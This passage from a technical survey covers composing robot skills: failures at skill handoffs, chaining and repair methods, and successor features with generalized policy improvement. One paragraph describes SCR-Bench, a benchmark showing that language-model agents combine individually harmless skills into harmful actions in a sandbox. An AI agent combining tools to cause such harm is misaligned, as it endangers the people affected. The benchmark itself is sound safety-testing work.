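A skill can also fail because of a change irrelevant to its task. Suppose one skill puts a potato in a bowl and the next moves the bowl onto a cabinet. The bowl can be moved with or without the potato, so a planner would ignore the potato. But a policy trained only on images of an empty bowl may fail when the bowl has a potato in it. *BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) named this problem observation space shift and introduced a benchmark to measure it.

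They took 44 single-skill tasks from LIBERO and wrote a program to alter the scenes. It could move or add an object, open or close a drawer, or put something in a container, but it avoided changes that would conflict with the skill's preconditions or goal. In the simplest test, each policy attempted every task with and without one change. Another test made two or three changes at once to represent the effects of several earlier skills. The last test used ten real chains of three skills and returned the robot to a neutral position between skills, which largely ruled out its pose as a cause of failure.

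After a single change that a planner would ignore, three methods that learn by imitating demonstrations did worse on 68%, 66% and 50% of the 44 tasks, and OpenVLA, a larger vision-language-action model, did worse on 66%. On those tasks, the average relative drops in success were 67%, 35%, 34% and 54% respectively. Over all 44 tasks, the average drops can therefore be at most about 46%, 23%, 17% and 36%.

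It isn't clear how much of the loss comes from appearance alone, because a potato also makes a bowl heavier and an open drawer can get in the arm's way. Changing an object's colour is a cleaner test because it leaves the physical task the same. Wei and colleagues tested four models on picking up an object. Changing the object's colour or adding another object nearby reduced success by at most 11.4 percentage points, while moving the target reduced it by 17 to 51 points. Each figure comes from only 35 runs, so a difference of 11.4 points is four runs. Even so, the results suggest that these models cope better with a new colour than with a new position.

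The same tests apply to discovered skills whose input is a list of state variables instead of images. Such a skill may depend on a variable irrelevant to its task, such as the position of a box in another room, because that variable hardly changed during training. The tester can change the variable in a clean state and check whether the skill still works.

### Restoring one part at a time

*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the tasks from Yang and colleagues to find out which changes make chains fail. The researchers studied ten chains of three skills. The skills succeeded 79% of the time on average from clean starts. In the chains, 88.5% of runs completed the first skill, 34.3% the first two, and 7.6% all three. The second skill therefore succeeded about 39% of the time when the first had, and the third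 about 22% of the time when the first two had. These losses are larger than usual because the researchers chose chains that the robot completed at most 30% of the time. Across all 20 chains they tested, 28.6% of runs finished.

When a skill stalled, they returned part of the scene to its clean state and let the skill continue. This table comes from a separate set of runs, which is why its first figure differs slightly from 7.6%.

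| What the researchers restored | Chains completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| Arm | 13.2% |
| Arm and drawers | 21.2% |
| Arm and objects other than the target | 26.8% |
| Everything | 51.8% |

Most of the recovery came from closing drawers and putting back objects that earlier skills had moved but the next skill did not have to handle. The object the next skill had to handle was seldom the problem, since it was typically within a centimetre of its usual place.

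Restoring the drawers added 8 points to the result for the arm alone, and restoring the other objects added about 14. If these effects were additive, restoring both would have raised success to 35%, but it rose to 52%. In some runs, the drawer and a displaced object must each have been enough to stop the skill, so fixing only one didn't help. Restoring parts one at a time can therefore make each look less harmful than it is. The tester can guard against this by also adding one change at a time to a clean start.

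Restoring the arm had a small effect, whereas Wei and colleagues found a large effect when they changed the robot's joints. The difference may be because the simulator in this experiment had already returned the arm to its home position between skills, so the arm's pose was unlikely to cause many failures. The pose may matter much more if a robot goes straight from one skill to the next.

Returning a drawer to its earlier position changes both what the robot sees and what it can bump into. Wagh and colleagues report chains in which an open drawer blocked a skill that had to place a bowl on the cabinet, so some of what they call observation-space shift is physical obstruction. A simulator could separate the two effects by hiding the open drawer from the cameras while leaving it in place, or by showing the drawer while letting the arm pass through it.

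To check whether the failures were just bad luck, they also ran a skill eight times from a handoff state, and it failed every time. From a clean start the skill succeeded about 35% of the time, and at that rate it would fail eight times in a row only 3% of the time. This test is useful only when the policy or the simulator has some randomness.

### Wrong objects, missed stops and bad choices

A skill that grasps the wrong cup gets the same failing score as one that grasps nothing, but the two need different training. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, distinguished these failures by counting how often a robot grasped any object as well as how often it grasped the one named in the instruction. During training, each of five objects appeared in only three of a table's five regions. The test put objects in regions where they had not appeared during training,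 so the objects and regions were familiar but their combinations were new.

With familiar combinations, the SmolVLA model grasped something in 57% of runs and held the right object at the end of 44%. With new combinations, it still grasped something in 31% of runs but never ended up holding the right object. It had apparently learned where each object usually stood instead of what it looked like. It also grasped objects less often, so choosing the wrong object was not the only problem. This matters for chains because an earlier skill often puts an object where it never stood during training.

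A discovered skill has no instruction to follow, but it can still act on whatever object is in a familiar place. The tester can check for this by swapping two objects in a clean start and recording which one the skill moves.

When a skill keeps running after it reaches its goal, the resulting failure can look like a bad handoff. Suppose a skill sets a cup on a table, keeps moving and knocks it over. The next skill starts with a fallen cup and fails. If the tester recorded when the goal was first met, they can start the next skill from that moment instead. If it then succeeds, the two skills work together and the stopping rule needs fixing. Bianchi and colleagues' comparison of stopping rules showed how much the rule can matter. Rui and colleagues had to rely on outside checks because their skills couldn't reliably signal that they had finished. The checks were 200 steps apart, so a skill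 had time to achieve its goal and then undo it.

The controller may also choose the wrong skill because two stages of a task look the same. Wei and colleagues give the example of a robot making popcorn. It faces a closed microwave both before and after putting the bag inside, but it should open the door the first time and turn the microwave on the second time. A controller that sees only the current image can't tell which to do. In a chain score, this mistake looks like a failure of the skill the controller called. Rerunning the chain with a script that calls the correct skills shows how much such mistakes lower the score.

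A chain can fail most of the time even when it includes a skill that usually succeeds on its own. Wei and colleagues trained a policy on two activities, and it succeeded in 78.7% of manipulation tests that started from restored states. When a planner combined it with another policy that handled navigation, the robot completed 18.0% of full tasks, up from 4.0% with the other policy alone. Navigation, the planner's choices, the timing of switches and bad handoffs could all have contributed to the remaining failures, but the experiment didn't vary them separately.

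### When a solo score predicts the result

In *Atomic-Probe Governance for Skill Updates in Compositional Robot Policies*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) found a case in which individual scores did predict how well a composition would work. They divided each of several simulated robot tasks into reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, and used reinforcement learning to train four versions of the module for each phase, differing only in their random seeds. They then swapped versions in and out of compositions while keeping the other modules and the starting states the same.

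The main task was to put a peg into a hole with two arms, and each module and composition was tested 100 times. One reaching module scored 88.0% on its own, while none of the other 15 modules scored above 32.0%. The table shows how each reaching module performed alone and with each of the four sets of remaining modules.

| Reaching module | Solo success | Average success in compositions |
|---|---|---|
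| Version 1 | 3% | 11.0% |
| Version 2 | 5% | 17.5% |
| Version 3 | 27% | 36.8% |
| Version 4 | 88% | 72.5% |

The two rankings are the same. For one pair of module sets, swapping the reaching module changed success by 52 points. The researchers also blended the network weights of the best reaching module with those of each of the others, which gave controllers that no training run had produced. Across 33 of these blended controllers, the correlation between solo success and success in a composition was 0.94, so the result is unlikely to depend on some other feature of the best module's random seed.

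Behavioural distance, which measures how much a module's actions differ from those of its alternatives, did not identify the best module. The best reaching module ranked third of four on this measure, and the most distinctive one succeeded 3% of the time on its own. The researchers also tested whether the best module succeeded because it prepared later modules for a wider range of states, but its end states were about 30% less spread out than the average for the other three.

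In this study, "solo" means that the module controls the whole episode, from the first movement until the peg is in the hole, whereas isolated success covers only the skill's own part of the task. A reaching module that scores 88% solo has therefore learned to do the entire task without any handoffs. The compositions containing this module succeeded between 68% and 77% of the time, so handing over to the other modules made the result worse than letting it continue alone.

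Solo scores were less informative for modules that couldn't do the whole task. The lifting module with the best average in compositions, 43.0%, had never succeeded solo, while the one with the best solo score, 6%, averaged 35.5% in compositions. These differences are small, and the researchers' claim mainly concerns a module far better than its alternatives.

In a second task, opening a door, even a very good module did not always help. One composition failed in all 30 of its runs. Swapping in a grasping module that scored 73.3% on its own raised the composition's success to 83.3%, but swapping in a placing module that scored 80.0% on its own left it at zero, because the runs failed before placing began. In the other three compositions, the choice of grasping module made little clear difference.

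Qin and colleagues also tested whether solo scores could be used instead of composition tests to decide whether to accept a new version of a module. They considered 48 possible replacements on the peg task and counted a replacement as good if it raised the composition's measured success. A rule based on solo scores and a rule that reran the composition were each right in 36 cases. But the second rule was designed to accept drops of less than five points, and all 12 of its errors were replacements that lowered success by less than that or left it unchanged. The equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that solo scores can be used instead of composition tests. In the paper's first version, which used 30 runs per test, rerunning the composition gave the correct decision in 87.5% of cases, compared with 64.6% for solo scores.

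These results are compatible with those from BEHAVIOR-1K because the two studies tested different things. Qin and colleagues compared versions of one module with everything else unchanged, while Rui and colleagues tested whether skills with good individual scores could complete a long plan. A score can rank versions correctly and still greatly overestimate how often the chain will finish. Ranking was also unusually easy on the peg task, where the best module led by 56 points. Single-skill rankings aren't dependable in general, since the three policies tested on DeCoBench ranked in the opposite order on chains.

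A solo score is a reasonable way to decide which version of a module to try first if some versions can do the whole task. Discovered skills can seldom do that. On four of the six tasks that Qin and colleagues first selected, every module scored zero solo, and on the easiest task every module scored 100%. Solo scores give no basis for choosing between modules in either case, so the tester has to run the skills from chained starts.

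Language-model agents have a similar safety problem. Their skills are packages of instructions and tools, and reviewers usually check each package separately. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether skills that seem harmless individually can cause harm in sequence. In one part of the benchmark, harmful outcomes were close to zero when an agent had only one of two skills. When it had both, they occurred in 33.6% of trials on average across nine models, because the agent used information from one skill to take a harmful action with the other. The rates ranged from zero to 91.5% depending on the model. The tests took place in a sandbox with simulated consequences and don't show how often such sequences arise in ordinary use.

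## Repairing a handoff and testing again

A repair can also be used to test the diagnosis behind it. The tester keeps the old version of each skill, repairs the two separately, and runs all four combinations from the same starting states. If repairing only the first skill restores the chain, the problem was where that skill stopped, and if repairing only the second does, the problem was the range of states it could start from.

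In the doorway example, the pair succeeds only 56% of the time, because half of the successful approaches end at a steep angle, from which the crossing skill usually fails. Suppose that retraining the approach skill cuts the share of steep endings to 10%, and that retraining the crossing skill raises its success from a steep angle to 90%. The pair then succeeds at these rates:

| | Old crossing skill | Retrained crossing skill |
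|---|---|---|
| Old approach skill | 56% | 89% |
| Retrained approach skill | 86% | 92% |

Either repair is enough here, so the fault lay in the mismatch between the two skills, and the tester can choose whichever repair takes less work. If only one repair helped, that would suggest the fault lay in one of the skills. For instance, if the approach skill sometimes wedged the robot against the door frame, the crossing skill might be unable to start from there however much it was trained.

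Retraining also gives a skill extra practice, which might help by itself. As a control, the tester can give a copy of the skill the same amount of training with its old starting states and reward.

### Building the chain backward from the goal

In skill chaining, the agent decides where a skill should end only after learning where the next one works. Konidaris and Barto, in *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining* (2009), introduced the method, and Bagaria and Konidaris (2020), in *Option Discovery Using Deep Skill Chaining*, adapted it to neural networks. The later version works as follows:

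1. The agent acts without skills until it has reached the goal a set number of times.
2. It takes the last few states of each successful run and fits a classifier around them. This is its first guess at where a goal-reaching skill could start.
3. It runs that skill repeatedly and refits the classifier to the successes and time-outs.
4. After a fixed number of episodes it freezes the classifier, then creates a new skill with a reward for entering the set of states that the classifier accepts.
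5. It repeats the last two steps for each new skill until one of the sets contains the task's starting state.

Konidaris and Barto tested the original skill chaining method on Pinball, in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles into a hole. Within 50 episodes, agents using it were earning much higher returns than agents without skills. They also gave some agents skills that skill chaining had already produced over 250 episodes of the same task. These agents did well from the first episode, so the benefit came from the skills themselves, not from the process of acquiring them.

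Deep skill chaining outperformed an agent without skills on all five of Bagaria and Konidaris's simulated tasks. In one task, the agent had to fetch a key before going to a lock. It got no reward for picking up the key, but it learned a skill for doing so because the next skill in the chain worked only with the key in hand.

These scores don't prove that every handoff between skills works, because the high-level policy could also choose single primitive actions and did so in parts of the published solutions. A tester can check the handoffs by removing the primitive actions and running the skills alone.

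An error in an initiation set does more damage here than in an ordinary test, because another skill trains to reach that set. *Robustly Learning Composable Options in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses two classifiers for each skill, one optimistic and one pessimistic. In the version that Klissarov and colleagues describe, the agent estimates the skill's chance of success from a state and the uncertainty in that estimate. Suppose the estimate is 0.6, the uncertainty is 0.3 and the threshold for a good target is 0.8. When deciding whether to run the skill, the agent adds the uncertainty and treats the chance as 0.9. When deciding where an earlier skill should aim, it subtracts the uncertainty and treats the chance as 0.3, so it rejects the state. The test for targets is stricter because a bad target can waste the whole training of the earlier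 skill, while a failed attempt uses one run and provides data.

The method's main weakness is that the agent has to reach the goal by chance before it can learn the first skill. Bagaria and Konidaris relied on random noise in the agent's actions to reach it, and they expect performance in large environments to depend on better exploration. Konidaris and Barto suggest that chains could also start from events other than reaching a task's goal, such as reaching a novel state, which would suit an agent that has no task yet.

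### Widening the later skill

Policy sequencing leaves the earlier skill unchanged and trains the later one from the states where the earlier one stopped. Clegg and colleagues introduced it in *Learning to Dress* (2018), a study of simulated characters putting on clothes. Nouri and colleagues used the same approach in their 2026 tests of navigation and a robot arm.

The navigation skills succeeded 55.5% of the time on unseen floor plans, while a single policy that learned the whole task succeeded 2.0% of the time, despite training for 500,000 steps rather than about 100,000. However, the skills followed a hand-written route for each floor plan, while the single policy had to find its own way. It succeeded only when the goal was in the room where it started, so the comparison provides little evidence about handoffs.

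The 95% success rate that each skill reached in training is not a fair baseline for handoffs either, because the final tests used new floor plans and removed the random actions that the agent still sometimes took in training. Random actions usually lower success, but they can also free an agent that is stuck turning back and forth. Isolating the handoff losses would require each skill's success rate on the new floor plans, both alone and in sequence, which the study doesn't report.

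In the robot-arm experiment, the arm had to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it. After training each skill, the researchers ran it 500 times, stored the full simulator state at the end of every success, and trained the next skill from those states. They then ran the chain 450 times, using 15 separately trained sets of skills.

| Skill | Success alone | Success in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 97.8% | 95.6% |
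| Grasp | 94.0% | 91.2% |
| Lift | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| All three | 90.7% (product) | 85.8% |

The chain did about five points worse than the product of the separate scores, but the handoffs did not cause all of that loss. Reaching comes first, so no handoff precedes it, yet its success fell by 2.2 points. This may be because training stopped once a skill had scored at least 95% in three consecutive evaluations, which makes stopping after a lucky stretch more likely. If only reaching had dropped, the chain would have succeeded 88.7% of the time, so the handoffs probably lowered success by about three points.

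This doesn't show how much the widening helped, because there was no version trained from ordinary starts to compare against. The grasping and lifting skills trained from the states the preceding skills left, and their individual scores apparently come from the same kind of start.

A single policy trained on the whole task succeeded more often than the chain, at 91.4%, but needed about 292,000 training steps to the chain's 195,000. Its training was also less consistent than the chain's. One of its 15 training runs failed completely, while the other 14 averaged about 98% success.

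### Narrowing the earlier skill

A skill that starts from more places often ends in more places too. If each skill in a chain makes the spread of an object's position 1.5 times as wide, an object that starts within 2 cm of its usual place could be about 10 cm away after four skills. Each skill would have to work from a wider range of positions than the one before. Funnel-shaped skills avoid this by reducing the spread.

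*Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) introduced T-STAR to prevent it. Like policy sequencing, T-STAR trains the later skill to start from a wider range of states, but it also rewards the earlier skill for stopping where the later one can start. For each skill, a discriminator learns to give scores near 1 to states from which that skill has succeeded and near 0 to states where the preceding skill stopped. When the preceding skill completes its task, it receives a bonus proportional to the score of its final state. This encourages the robot to keep the loose parts in order while it attaches one of them.

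The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm that assembled a table and a chair in four steps each. Each method was given 200 million training steps in total.

| | Policy sequencing | T-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Tables finished | 59% | 87% |
| Chairs finished | 0% | 56% |

On the chair, policy sequencing learned the first three steps but not the fourth. T-STAR's average progress was 0.89, with each step counting for 0.25. That is the highest average possible when 56% of runs finish, so nearly all of its unfinished runs must also have stopped at the last step. The bonus therefore helped at the final handoff, after three skills could have disturbed the parts. Plots of the third skill's end states support this explanation. As training continued, the end states spread out under policy sequencing but shrank slightly under T-STAR. The simulator returned the arm to its initial pose after every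 step, so the result concerns only the positions of the parts.

*SCaR* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2024) adjusts both sides of the handoff by moving the earlier skill's endings and the later skill's starts toward each other. While training each skill, it also automatically adjusts the balance between imitating demonstrations and earning the task's reward. The table gives average progress, where 1 normally means that every run finished.

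| Method | Six furniture tasks | Two kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy sequencing | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| T-STAR | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| SCaR, adjusting only the earlier skill's endings | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| SCaR | 0.94 | 0.78 |

The last two rows make the best comparison, because those versions differ only in whether they adjust both sides. The T-STAR row is less reliable. Its results for the table and the chair match those in the 2021 paper, including the standard deviations, so the researchers probably copied them. If so, T-STAR had at most 25 million steps of initial training per skill, while SCaR had 150 million.

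The robot's arm was also pushed before the second step of a two-step chair assembly. T-STAR's average progress fell from 0.90 to 0.60, and SCaR's from 0.96 to 0.85. SCaR was clearly more robust, but average progress doesn't show by how much. In a two-step task, progress of 0.60 could mean that between 20% and 60% of runs finished, while 0.85 means that at least 70% did.

Both methods trained their skills partly on demonstrations, which aren't available for discovered skills. But T-STAR's discriminator learns from the start and end states of the agent's own runs, so the bonus should also work for discovered skills.

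### Adding a policy between two skills

If the tester doesn't want to change either skill, perhaps because other chains depend on both, a third policy can take the robot from where the first skill stops to where the second one works. Lee, Sun and colleagues called this a transition policy in *Composing Complex Skills by Learning Transition Policies* (2019). In *Training Transition Policies via Distribution Matching for Complex Tasks* (2021), Byun and Perrault trained such policies to match the states at a handoff to those from which the next skill starts. According to Lee, Lim and colleagues, transition policies can fail if the first skill ends too far from the second skill's starting states, or if something other than the robot has to change.

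A recovery policy does a similar job but runs only after a failure. In *RecoveryChaining*, Vats, Jha and colleagues (2025) trained one for a robot arm that followed a fixed sequence of hand-designed skills. They ran the sequence in simulation and saved the states in which a detector reported a failure, such as a collision. The recovery policy's training started from these states. At each step, the policy could make a small movement or hand control back to any skill in the sequence, which then ran from that skill to the end. It received a reward only if the robot completed the task, so it had to learn both how to recover and where to rejoin the sequence.

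| Task | Skills alone | With recovery policy | Share of failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move bread between bins | 70% | 90% | 67% |
| Put a box on a shelf | 51% | 83% | 65% |
| Put a box on a cluttered shelf | 38% | 57% | 31% |

A recovery policy that aimed for previously learned initiation sets did much worse, reaching 76%, 56% and 43%. One reason is that a skill may work from states that never occur in its usual runs. After a collision twisted the box in the gripper, the new policy learned to move deeper into the shelf before starting the placing skill, so the back of the shelf pushed the box straight. The designers had meant that skill to start outside the shelf. A tester who measures initiation sets only from normal runs could miss useful handoffs like this one.

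Because the original skills didn't change, each recovery shows that the robot could still finish the task from a state it had failed in. A recovery doesn't always show that the original skills could have finished it, since the recovery policy could have completed the task by itself. To tell the difference, the tester should record how often the recovery policy hands control back and to which skill. The method also depends on a good simulator and on a detector that stops the robot before the damage is permanent.

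### Choosing endings for the rest of the chain

A skill can end in a state that suits the next skill but not the one after it. *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of one robot arm handing a block to another. The second arm may take the block successfully but hold it at an angle that makes it impossible to place on a peg.

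ViSkill learns a value function that estimates the probability of completing the whole task from each state where a skill might stop. A separate policy uses these values to set a target for each skill. The skills stay fixed during this stage, so the method changes only where they end.

On three simulated surgical training tasks, ViSkill succeeded 85%, 82% and 57% of the time, compared with 68%, 65% and 45% for a version of T-STAR that the researchers adapted to their own system. The original T-STAR made no progress on these tasks, possibly because the robot earned a reward only for finishing. On two of the tasks, the researchers also tested other ways of choosing the endings.

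| Basis for choosing an ending | Peg transfer | Peg board |
|---|---|---|
| Success of a single skill | 61.4% | 60.3% |
| Match at the next handoff | 66.2% | 64.1% |
| Match at all later handoffs | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| Success of the whole task | 85.2% | 81.8% |

Looking beyond the next handoff raised success by 10 to 13 points when the criterion was a match between states, and by more than 20 points when the criterion was success. A chain can therefore fail often even though its skills could complete the task if they ended in better-chosen states. On a real surgical robot, replaying motions from the simulator completed the peg transfer in 16 of 20 trials.

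Mishra, Xue and colleagues, in *Generative Skill Chaining* (2023), choose the endings when planning, without training on the full sequence. For each skill, a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, learns which start states, skill settings and end states occur together. For two skills in sequence, the method combines their models as

p(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂) ∝ q₁(s₀, a₀, s₁) × q₂(s₁, a₁, s₂) / q₂(s₁)

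Here s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the states before, between and after the two skills, and a₀ and a₁ are the skills' settings, such as where to grasp. The middle state s₁ has to be plausible both as the end of the first skill and as the start of the second. Both models include s₁, so the division keeps it from being counted twice. A second version of the formula divides by q₁(s₁) instead, and the method blends the two versions, with equal weight by default.

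The method generates all the steps together, so a requirement at the end of the plan can affect the first action. For example, if the robot will later use a hook to pull a box closer, that can affect how it picks up the hook. The method needs the order of the skills and the exact positions of all objects. Like ViSkill, it also needs skills with adjustable targets or settings, which many discovered skills lack.

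### Retesting after a repair

A successful test of a repaired chain shows that its skills now work in one order, from the kinds of starting state tested. The repair may have made them work worse elsewhere. For example, an approach skill that now always ends facing the doorway may no longer suit a skill that presses a button beside the doorway. T-STAR, SCaR and ViSkill all trained and tested their skills in a fixed order, so their results don't show whether this happened.

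Nouri and colleagues tested a limited form of reuse by keeping the reaching, grasping and lifting skills unchanged and training a new skill to place the cube on top of another. The first three skills finished their part in 385 of 450 runs, almost exactly as often as before, although this time the robot could retry. The new skill succeeded in 322 of those, so the robot completed 71.6% of all runs. This shows that a new skill can follow lifting if it trains on the states where lifting ends. The first three skills always ran in their original order, so the test couldn't show whether grasping could follow anything except reaching.

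After any repair, the tester should first rerun the changed skill from its original, clean starting states. If it now succeeds less often on its own, the repair has made it less useful in general in order to fit one neighbour. The tester should then retest the handoffs into and out of that skill. In a set of twenty skills, changing one affects only 39 of the 400 ordered pairs, so running 60 trials of each affected pair would take 2,340 runs, compared with 24,000 for all pairs. Finally, the tester should run longer chains in orders not used in the repair.

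If another handoff has become worse, the tester can keep both versions of the skill and let the controller treat them as separate. This preserves the old uses but adds pairs to test. Training can also prepare skills for many orders from the start. *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (2023) does this by training skills against an adversary that picks the sequence of subtasks, to improve the worst case rather than the average. Such skills may do slightly worse in the most common order than skills tuned to it, so the tester should report both the worst and the average result.

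## Combining policies without further training

Repairing a chain usually involves retraining a skill or adding a new one. Composition in policy, where several skills shape each action, can work without either, but the agent then needs a quick way to predict how much reward each old skill would get on a new task.

### Successor features

The agent can measure how well an old policy does on a new task by running it there many times, but this is slow. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) introduced a faster method for tasks that share an environment and differ only in their rewards. It extends Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts how often a policy will visit each state.

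Suppose the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ is a list of numbers describing the step, such as whether the robot picked up a cup and whether it bumped into a wall. The task vector, w, contains the value of each feature in a particular task. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Substituting this sum into the definition of an action value gives

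Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The vector of successor features, ψ(s, a), gives the expected discounted sum of each feature when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the task. Evaluating the policy on a task takes one dot product, between ψ(s, a) and the task's weights. If a policy's successor features are 2 for cups and 0.4 for bumps, its value is 1.8 on a task with weights (1, −0.5) and −1.8 on a task with weights (0.1, −5).

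Successor features obey the same kind of recursion as ordinary action values, with each feature in place of the reward:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′, π(s′))]

Successor features follow a recursion like the one for value functions, so standard reinforcement-learning methods can learn them, including from steps that a different policy took. A tester can freeze a discovered skill and learn its successor features from recorded data. The recursion assumes that the policy keeps running, so if a skill always stops after 50 steps, the tester needs either to include the remaining time in the state or to predict the features as if the skill had no time limit.

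The agent also needs the new task vector, w. If nobody supplies it, the agent can estimate it from a sample of states with known rewards. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives the usual method, least squares, which picks the w that minimises the average of (r − φ · w)². This doesn't require training a policy. The sample has to include the relevant events, since the agent can't estimate the value of a cup from data in which it never picks one up.

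Any reward fits the formula if it is itself one of the features, but a feature made for one task may be useless for others. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) made this approach practical by using the rewards of several earlier tasks as the features. Each successor feature of a policy is then the policy's ordinary action value on one of those tasks. An agent that knows these values can evaluate the policy on any weighted sum of the old rewards.

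### Generalized policy improvement

In ordinary policy improvement, the agent computes the action values of one policy and then always takes the action with the highest value. The resulting policy is at least as good as the original. Generalized policy improvement, or GPI, does the same with a set of policies:

π(s) = the action a with the largest value of maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of policy i on the new task. The agent chooses again at every step, so its next action may come from a different policy. If the values are exact, GPI guarantees that

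Q_GPI(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

for every state and action. Other ways of blending policies, such as averaging their actions, don't have this guarantee.

To see why it holds, suppose the agent takes action a, chooses its next action by GPI, and then follows whichever old policy gives that action the highest value. This is worth at least as much as following any one policy i after a, because policy i's own next action was among GPI's options. By the same reasoning, each additional GPI step before settling on an old policy keeps the value the same or raises it. As the number of GPI steps grows, discounting shrinks the contribution of the final old policy towards zero, so the value approaches that of using GPI forever.

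When the predictions are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens to

Q_GPI(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

With a discount of 0.9 the possible loss is 20ε, and with 0.99 it is 200ε.

GPI works with any accurate action values, whether or not they come from successor features. Successor features are a way to get these values for a new task with little computation. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, applies GPI to rewards that can be any function of the features, not just a weighted sum. For each possible feature value, its agent predicts how often that value will occur, with later occurrences discounted. It then multiplies each prediction by the new reward for that value and adds the results.

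### The distance from the optimum

The guarantee only compares GPI with the old policies, which may all be bad at the new task. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues also proved a limit on how far GPI can fall short of the best possible policy, provided that each old policy j is optimal for its own task vector wⱼ:

Q*(s, a) − Q_GPI(s, a) ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × (φ_max × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

Q* is the value of the best policy for the new task. The terms on the right are:

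- minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖, the distance from the new task vector to the nearest one for which the agent has a policy.
- φ_max, the length of the longest feature vector that any step can produce. Multiplied by the distance, it limits how much the rewards of the two tasks can differ in one step.
- ε, the largest error in any predicted action value, whether it comes from the successor features or from the task vector.
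- 2 / (1 − γ), which adds up these differences over all future steps. For the distance term, the factor of 2 appears because a difference in reward can both raise the new optimum and lower what the old policy earns.

The bound supports the idea of a skill library, since an agent's loss is limited on every task if its policies cover the possible task vectors closely enough. It also suggests saving memory by storing a new policy only if its task vector is far from those already in the library.

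The bound may not apply to discovered skills, because a skill trained for diversity isn't optimal for any known task vector unless its training reward is among the features. The basic guarantee still holds, since it doesn't depend on where the policies came from.

The 2018 paper extended the bound to rewards that aren't weighted sums of the features by adding a term for the largest difference between the true reward and the features' approximation of it. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, measured all three sources of loss in a grid world with 104 states, which is small enough to compute each one exactly. More detailed features reduced the error in representing rewards, eventually to zero, but the distance term grew because the same number of policies had to cover a larger space of tasks.

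They also tested universal successor features, which use one model to predict the successor features of the best policy for any task vector. This removes the distance term, but the model's predictions were less accurate than successor features fitted separately to each policy. The total error was similar for both methods.

### A two-state example

GPI can find the best behaviour from one state but miss it from another. This happens in a small example with two states and a discount of 0.9.

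- From s0, one step ends the episode at left, with features (1, 0), or at right, with features (0, 1). A third action leads to s1 and produces no features.
- From s1, one step ends the episode at centre, with features (0.7, 0.7), or returns to s0 with no features.

The agent has two policies, one optimal for the first feature and one for the second. The first policy goes left from s0. From s1, it returns to s0 and then goes left, because 0.9 × 1 is more than the 0.7 available at centre. The second policy does the same but goes right.

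The new task gives both features a weight of 1. For each action, the table shows the value both old policies predict, what the agent earns if it takes that action and then follows GPI, and the most it could earn after that action.

| Action | Old policies' prediction | With GPI afterwards | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0: left or right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| s0: go to s1 | 0.81 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
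| s1: centre | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| s1: return to s0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.13 |

From s1, GPI goes to centre and earns 1.4, while each old policy earns 0.9. This is the best possible result, and neither old policy takes that action.

From s0, the step to s1 has a value of 0.81 under both old policies, so GPI goes left or right and earns 1.0. Going to s1 and then to centre would earn 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26. The guarantee still holds, because each old policy also earns 1.0 from s0.

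GPI misses the better path because each prediction assumes that the agent will follow an old policy after the next action. Both old policies would turn back at s1, so the prediction of 0.81 is correct for them, but it doesn't account for GPI itself going to centre.

The agent can correct this by computing the successor features of the GPI policy and adding that policy to the set. For the step to s1 they are 0.9 × (0.7, 0.7) = (0.63, 0.63), which gives a value of 1.26 on the new task, so a second round of GPI takes the better path. But in a large environment, learning these successor features means further training. Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, avoid this by computing the successor features of all possible policies together. Their method works backward from later decisions, so it can join the step to s1 with the step to centre even though no old policy contains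 both. It finds the best policy for any new weights, but it needs an accurate model of the environment, and an exact version can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps. The researchers tested it only on small problems, such as an 18-by-18 grid.

For the new task, the bound from the previous section allows a loss of up to 20, because the nearest old task vector is at distance 1 and the longest feature vector has length 1. The actual loss from s0 is 0.26, and no policy could earn more than 1.4 from either state, so the bound is too loose to replace a test.

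Distance is also a poor guide to which tasks will go badly. Suppose both weights are −1, which puts the task more than twice as far from the nearest old one. The old policies predict a return of −0.81 for going from s0 to s1, which is better than the −1 for ending at left or right. From s1 they predict −0.9 for going back, which is better than the −1.4 at centre. GPI therefore moves back and forth forever and earns 0, the best possible return, while each old policy would earn −1 from s0. The old policies' predictions always include a penalty in the near future, but GPI never reaches it.

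### Testing on held-out tasks

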